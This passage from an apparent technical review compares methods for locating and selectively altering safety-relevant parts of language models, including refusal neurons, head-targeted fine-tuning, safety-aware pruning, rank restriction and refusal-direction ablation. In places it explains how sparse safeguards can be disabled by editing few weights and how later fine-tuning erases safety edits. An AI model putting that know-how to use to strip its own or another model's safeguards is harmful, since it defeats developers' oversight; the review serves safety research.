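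However, interventions that altered more than a quarter of the weights had similar effects on refusal, so changing the 1% is enough to produce the effect but may not be the only way to do so. If a safeguard depends on few weights, anyone with access to the model can disable it by changing only those, which is a reason to spread safeguards more widely.

Ahmad and colleagues found that in each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on whether the model called a statement true or false. This ability is related to honesty, but a model can correctly judge a statement false and still assert it, so finding these neurons does not locate honesty itself.

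Deception is harder to search for. Patching needs one prompt that produces the behaviour, a similar one that doesn't, and an answer that reveals the difference, but nobody has reliable examples of a capable model hiding its aims. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current interpretability methods suit the most serious failures, which behavioural tests handle badly.

### How far locations agree

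Different methods often pick different parts of a model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits found by attribution patching with integrated gradients and by ACDC, an older method of automated patching. Their overlap, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, was 0.60 in a model with 70 million parameters and 0.28 in one with 1.4 billion. For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.28 means that each shares about 44% of its connections with the other.

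A redundant model can contain several sufficient circuits, so two methods can find circuits with low overlap and both be right. A constraint on one of those circuits might then leave another untouched. Arora and colleagues found that the methods that did well on MIB broadly agreed with one another, while the weaker ones differed from them mainly over MLP layers and hardly at all over attention heads. MLP layers often supply stored facts, so errors there are a problem when the aim is to find dangerous knowledge.

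The results also depend on the choice of prompts. Mueller and colleagues explain that if the corrupted prompt replaces Mary with a random name instead of swapping the two names, the search is for what distinguishes the right name from a random one, which is a different task. Even with a fixed task, some connections helped on one sample of prompts and hurt on another, and a team in the 2025 competition improved its circuits by discarding those connections. But related tasks can share components. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same two attention heads ranked highly for addition, subtraction and questions about months.

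The location of a property differs from one model to another. The neurons behind the true-or-false verdicts were in layer 18 of Llama, layers 28 and 33 of Gemma, layers 22 and 24 of Qwen, and layers 19 and 20 of Mistral. The general pattern was the same in all four, but a developer would have to repeat the search for every new model.

### Searching afterwards or assigning a location beforehand

Gradient routing avoids the search by deciding before training which part of the model will learn a subject. However, GRAM needed 40 million labelled tokens for each subject and a model trained from scratch. By comparison, the largest search in *Slaying the Hydra* took about a quarter of an hour, and the multiple-choice task in MIB provides only 110 training questions. For a single behaviour in a finished model, searching takes far less data and computation.

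Assignment is more reliable, at least for knowledge, because removal with GRAM held up under retraining about as well as data filtering did. The patching studies don't test retraining. They measure a model's behaviour immediately after researchers change a component, and even then other components partly compensate for the change. Training under a constraint would give the model far more opportunity to shift the behaviour to other components.

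A developer could reduce this risk by constraining the components found, training the model further, and searching again until no backup remains. Each round takes few model runs, but the constraint grows with every backup added, and if there are many, it may cover much of the network. Targeting would then save almost nothing compared with a uniform constraint.

This comparison is indirect, because the searches mostly concern grammar, names and arithmetic, while the assigned modules hold subjects such as virology. A model trained with gradient routing would allow a direct test. Its developer knows which module holds the virology knowledge, so other researchers could search for that knowledge without being told where it is. The share of the module they missed would estimate how much a search misses in an ordinary model. The estimate would probably be too low, since knowledge gathered in one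 module should be easier to find than knowledge scattered by normal training.

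## Changing only selected parts of a trained model

Once developers know which components of a trained model matter, they can control which ones further training may change, or which ones the model may use for a given request. These methods leave the architecture unchanged, but researchers can still use them to measure the drawbacks of uniform constraints by starting with the same model and safety data and varying only how much of the network is constrained.

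### Gradient conflict

Training lowers a loss by moving each weight a small step against its gradient. Safety training follows the gradient of a safety loss, but the same weights also support other abilities, whose loss has a different gradient. For a small step of size η,

change in capability loss ≈ −η × (g_s · g_c)

where g_s is the safety gradient, g_c is the capability gradient, and the dot product multiplies them weight by weight and adds up the results. If the dot product is negative, the gradients conflict, and a step that makes the model safer also makes it less capable.

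Take two weights, one in each of two attention heads, with g_s = (2, 1) and g_c = (−1, 1). The dot product is −2 + 1 = −1. The first head contributes −2 and the second +1, so the conflict comes entirely from the first head. With η = 0.1, a developer has three options:

| Update direction | Change in safety loss | Change in capability loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full safety gradient, (2, 1) | −0.50 | +0.10 |
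| Projected gradient, (1.5, 1.5) | −0.45 | 0 |
| First head frozen, (0, 1) | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The projected gradient is the closest one to g_s that no longer conflicts with g_c. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, derive it for conflicting gradients as

g_s − (g_s · g_c / |g_c|²) × g_c

This rule is uniform because it uses one dot product for all the weights. In the example, it keeps 90% of the safety progress without reducing capability, while freezing the first head keeps only 20%. So greater conflict in one head than another doesn't by itself justify treating them differently. But the calculation holds only for small steps, and projection protects only the abilities that g_c represents.

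*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tests a similar projection on a whole model, Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary safety fine-tuning reduced the model's score for following instructions from 64.3% to 57.3%, while fine-tuning with projection reduced it only to 63.0%. With projection, the safety score on one set of harmful requests rose from 44.8% to 87.4%, slightly below the 90.5% from ordinary fine-tuning. Projection increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

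The choice of reference data affected accuracy in a related experiment. The original model answered 3.3% of a set of difficult factual questions correctly. A projection based only on examples of helpfulness lowered the score to 1.9%. With examples of truthfulness added, the score was 3.4% when the researchers recalculated the reference gradients during training and 1.5% when they did not.

### Updating only the heads with little conflict

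Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, argue that uniform rules overlook large differences between attention heads. Before safety training, they give each head a score,

conflict score = O × S

where O measures how strongly the safety and capability gradients oppose each other in that head, and S measures how sensitive the model's performance is to switching the head off. They rank the heads by this score, fine-tune the lowest quarter and freeze the rest. Scoring takes about a minute per head, or most of a day for the 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

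In the main experiments, every version uses LoRA adapters to change only the query weights, which help determine which tokens a head attends to. The "uniform" version therefore covers all heads but leaves the MLP layers and most attention weights frozen. Capability is the average score on two knowledge tests and two mathematics tests, and safety is the average score on three sets of harmful prompts.

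With ordinary fine-tuning, the Llama model's capability score depended on how many heads changed and in which order the researchers added them:

| Share of heads updated | Lowest conflict first | Highest conflict first |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 61.3 | 56.0 |
| 50% | 57.9 | 54.8 |
| 75% | 56.0 | 57.8 |
| 100% | 36.8 | 36.8 |

The original model scored 66.1 on capability and 67.2 on safety. Every updated version scored between 90 and 95 on safety. Updating all heads lowered capability by 29 points, while updating only the best quarter lowered it by 5 points and improved safety at least as much.

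Cai and colleagues attribute most of the damage to a small group of high-conflict heads, but the table does not support this. Changing the riskiest quarter of heads along with the other three quarters lowers capability from 56.0 to 36.8, but adding the safest quarter last lowers it slightly more, from 57.8 to 36.8. The number of heads changed together must matter too.

They also combined each selection of heads with PCGrad, a projection method. The results are averages of three runs, with capability first and safety second:

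| Heads updated, with projection | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 59.7 / 89.8 | 74.1 / 77.0 | 38.6 / 58.9 |
| Random 25% | 60.2 / 89.8 | 57.7 / 74.6 | 35.8 / 65.9 |
| Highest-conflict 25% | 62.0 / 91.4 | 55.7 / 77.3 | 34.9 / 68.6 |
| Lowest-conflict 25% | 64.8 / 89.7 | 74.2 / 80.4 | 36.5 / 65.4 |

On Llama, projection alone recovers 23 of the 29 points lost by updating all heads, and targeting recovers another 5. On Qwen, targeting does not change capability and improves safety by about 3 points. On Mistral, it improves safety by 6 points but lowers capability by 2, so the paper's claim that targeting consistently gives the highest capability is wrong for that model. Much of the apparent loss from uniform treatment seems to come from using a crude uniform rule.

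The random selection separates the effect of which heads are changed from the effect of how many. On Llama, changing a random quarter of the heads does about as much damage as changing them all, so the benefit comes from choosing the right heads. On Qwen, changing a random quarter does far more damage than changing them all, mainly because the school mathematics score falls from 88.2% to 36.2%, so a badly targeted update can be worse than a uniform one.

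Some of these losses may be changes in behavior rather than lost knowledge. After ordinary fine-tuning of all heads, the model sometimes gave an answer without showing any working, or refused to calculate a babysitter's pay. The safety score can't detect such refusals because it uses only harmful prompts.

Cai and colleagues also divide the capability lost by the safety gained, which helps compare versions that differ in both. On a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, their scores give a ratio of 0.71 for ordinary fine-tuning of all heads and 0.21 for fine-tuning only the lowest-conflict quarter. With preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers, targeting improved both capability and safety scores on Llama and Qwen. The Mistral result is unreliable because six of its seven test scores exactly match those from ordinary fine-tuning, probably through a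 copying error.

The evidence for the conflict score itself is weaker. Choosing heads by O alone gave nearly the same ratio as the full score on Llama (0.21 instead of 0.19) and Qwen (0.16 instead of 0.15), and a better one on Mistral (0.13 instead of 0.19), although Cai and colleagues say that the score needs both parts. When they calculated it from mathematics questions instead of general knowledge, the quarter of Llama's heads rated safest to update was the most damaging to update. They suspect that switching off one head rarely breaks a chain of reasoning because other heads compensate, so S underestimates that head's importance. Backup heads cause the same problem in searches for circuits.

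### Pruning that spares safety circuits

Developers also alter models to reduce the computation they need, which can weaken safety by accident. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) starts from a method that chooses which channels to skip for each batch of prompts, instead of using a fixed budget for each layer. The method runs a small sample of the input through the next few layers, estimates which channels matter, and skips the rest.

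They add a safety exemption. They first record how active each channel is on harmful and harmless prompts. If a new input resembles the harmful ones, the method keeps the channels most active on harmful prompts, up to 30% of the total, and fills the remaining places by the usual ranking. (The printed formula for checking this resemblance has the wrong sign and would trigger on harmless inputs.) Both methods remove the same number of channels, so they can be compared directly. False acceptance is the rate at which the pruned model fails to refuse prompts that the unpruned model refuses.

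| Model | Channels removed | False acceptance, ordinary pruning | False acceptance, with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 15% | 29.0% | 20.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30% | 31.3% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30% | 16.9% | 9.2% |

The exemption helps in every case, but Llama still loses much of its safety. Patel and colleagues did not compare general abilities under the two methods, so the exemption's effect on those abilities is unknown. They also did not try exempting an equal number of other channels. A channel that is active on harmful prompts may represent the dangerous subject rather than the decision to refuse, so the results don't establish that the method found refusal circuits.

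### Lowering the rank on request

In computer security, least privilege means giving each user only the access a task requires. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, apply this idea inside a language model by limiting the rank of its weight matrices. The rank is the number of independent directions in which a matrix's output can vary. They write each chosen matrix as an ordered sum of simple pieces and use only the first g:

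W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Each b is a column of numbers and each a is a row. The restriction is reversible because raising g restores the missing pieces. Simply cutting pieces from a trained model ruins it, so the researchers fine-tune the pieces at both full rank and one randomly chosen lower rank in every step.

One study compared a fixed rank for all requests with a rule that starts low and raises the rank when the model is uncertain. When deciding whether one string contained another, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 93% with an average fixed rank of 299 out of 896, and 90% with an average adaptive rank of 178. On a bracket-matching task, the two rules needed almost the same rank. The adaptive rule saves rank when tasks vary in difficulty, but it may run the model several times. It also grants more capability to harder requests, including dangerous ones, so a safety system would need a separate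 way to decide who should have access.

To remove chosen subjects, Rauba and colleagues searched for combinations of MLP matrices and ranks that lowered accuracy in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, while preserving computer science, mathematics and physics. Most single reductions had no significant effect, but a few affected some subjects much more than others, and combining several of these produced the intended pattern. They describe the damage to other subjects as limited, and their search penalised any loss of more than one percentage point in a preserved subject.

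This is modest evidence of selectivity. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* reports that the instruction-tuned version of this half-billion-parameter model scores only about 37% on general knowledge, where guessing would give 25%, so scores in any subject have little room to fall. School-style chemistry questions are also a poor measure of dangerous expertise.

Another experiment tested whether low rank removes an ability or only hides it. The researchers told Pythia-1B not to answer questions about brackets. At high rank, a simple classifier could still read the correct answer from the model's activations, but at low rank it did little better than chance. But this test lowered the rank throughout the modified layers, so it doesn't show that selective suppression removes chemistry knowledge. The full weights also remain on the developer's computers, unlike a deleted module. Rauba and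 colleagues warn that unusual prompts or further fine-tuning may recover what the restriction suppresses.

### Side effects on related behaviours

In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) tested how far a change to one behaviour spreads to others. They studied five kinds of refusal: harmful requests, copyright, sexual content, deception and violations of platform policy. For each kind, they compared the model's activations when told to comply and when told to refuse, and found the two directions in which the activations differed most. They then removed those directions from the activations and measured the change in the log-odds of refusing.

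| Model | Average change in the chosen category | Average change in the other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 |

The other categories changed 91% to 96% as much as the chosen one. Removing random directions changed the log-odds by at most 0.025, so the effect depends on which two directions are removed. The side effects were also uneven. In Gemma, removing the directions for deception strongly affected refusals of harmful and sexual requests, but removing the directions for those two categories had little effect on refusals of deceptive requests.

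At one layer of Gemma, removing one direction was more selective than removing two or three, but had a weaker effect. It changed the chosen category by 2.1 and the others by 1.2. Removing two directions changed the chosen category by 4.3 and the others by 3.8. Removing a third raised the change in the other categories to 5.1 without increasing the change in the chosen one, which was 4.2.

Part of the overlap comes from the experiment's design. The researchers used the same instructions to comply or refuse in every category and did not remove the general decision to refuse before the intervention, so deleting that shared signal would affect all five categories. When Sharma and colleagues separated shared directions from private ones, removing the private ones often had more specific effects. The experiment is strong evidence that different refusals share mechanisms, but it doesn't show that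 changing refusal alters unrelated behaviours to the same extent.

Safety also appears to share directions in the weights with ordinary learning. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) finds that updates from helpful and harmful training overlap strongly, and that filtering out safety-related directions also suppresses general learning. This is compatible with the results on individual heads, since some heads can have less conflict than others even if none is devoted to safety. But the overlap limits how precise a targeted update can be.

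### Whether small changes survive later training

Companies often fine-tune a model again for a new task, which can undo earlier changes. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing selected weights to edit facts, then fine-tuning the models. Fine-tuning usually made the edits less reliable, but the size of the effect varied greatly. After 1,000 edits by one method, Llama 2 gave the edited answer 93% of the time, and fine-tuning with LoRA reduced this to 50%. In GPT-J, fine-tuning all the weights reduced the success rate of edits made by the same method only from 99.3% to 99.0%.

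Cheng and colleagues found that freezing the edited layers and training only the others erased more edits than training every layer. An edit depends on the signals that reach it and on how later layers use its output, so it can fail even if its own weights stay the same. A developer who tries to protect a targeted safety change by freezing the relevant components would face the same risk.

Wen and Zhang report in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) that fine-tuning erases edited facts much more readily than facts learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning can also undo safety edits. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) describes an image generator in which an edit that prevented nudity stopped working while the model was learning a cartoon style, although the style did not require nudity.

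None of these experiments compares a targeted safety change with a uniform one under the same later training, so they do not show that targeting itself makes safety less durable. Cai and colleagues did not fine-tune their models again after safety training. Until someone does, developers would have to retest a targeted change after every update and perhaps search for the components again, which adds to the work of localisation.
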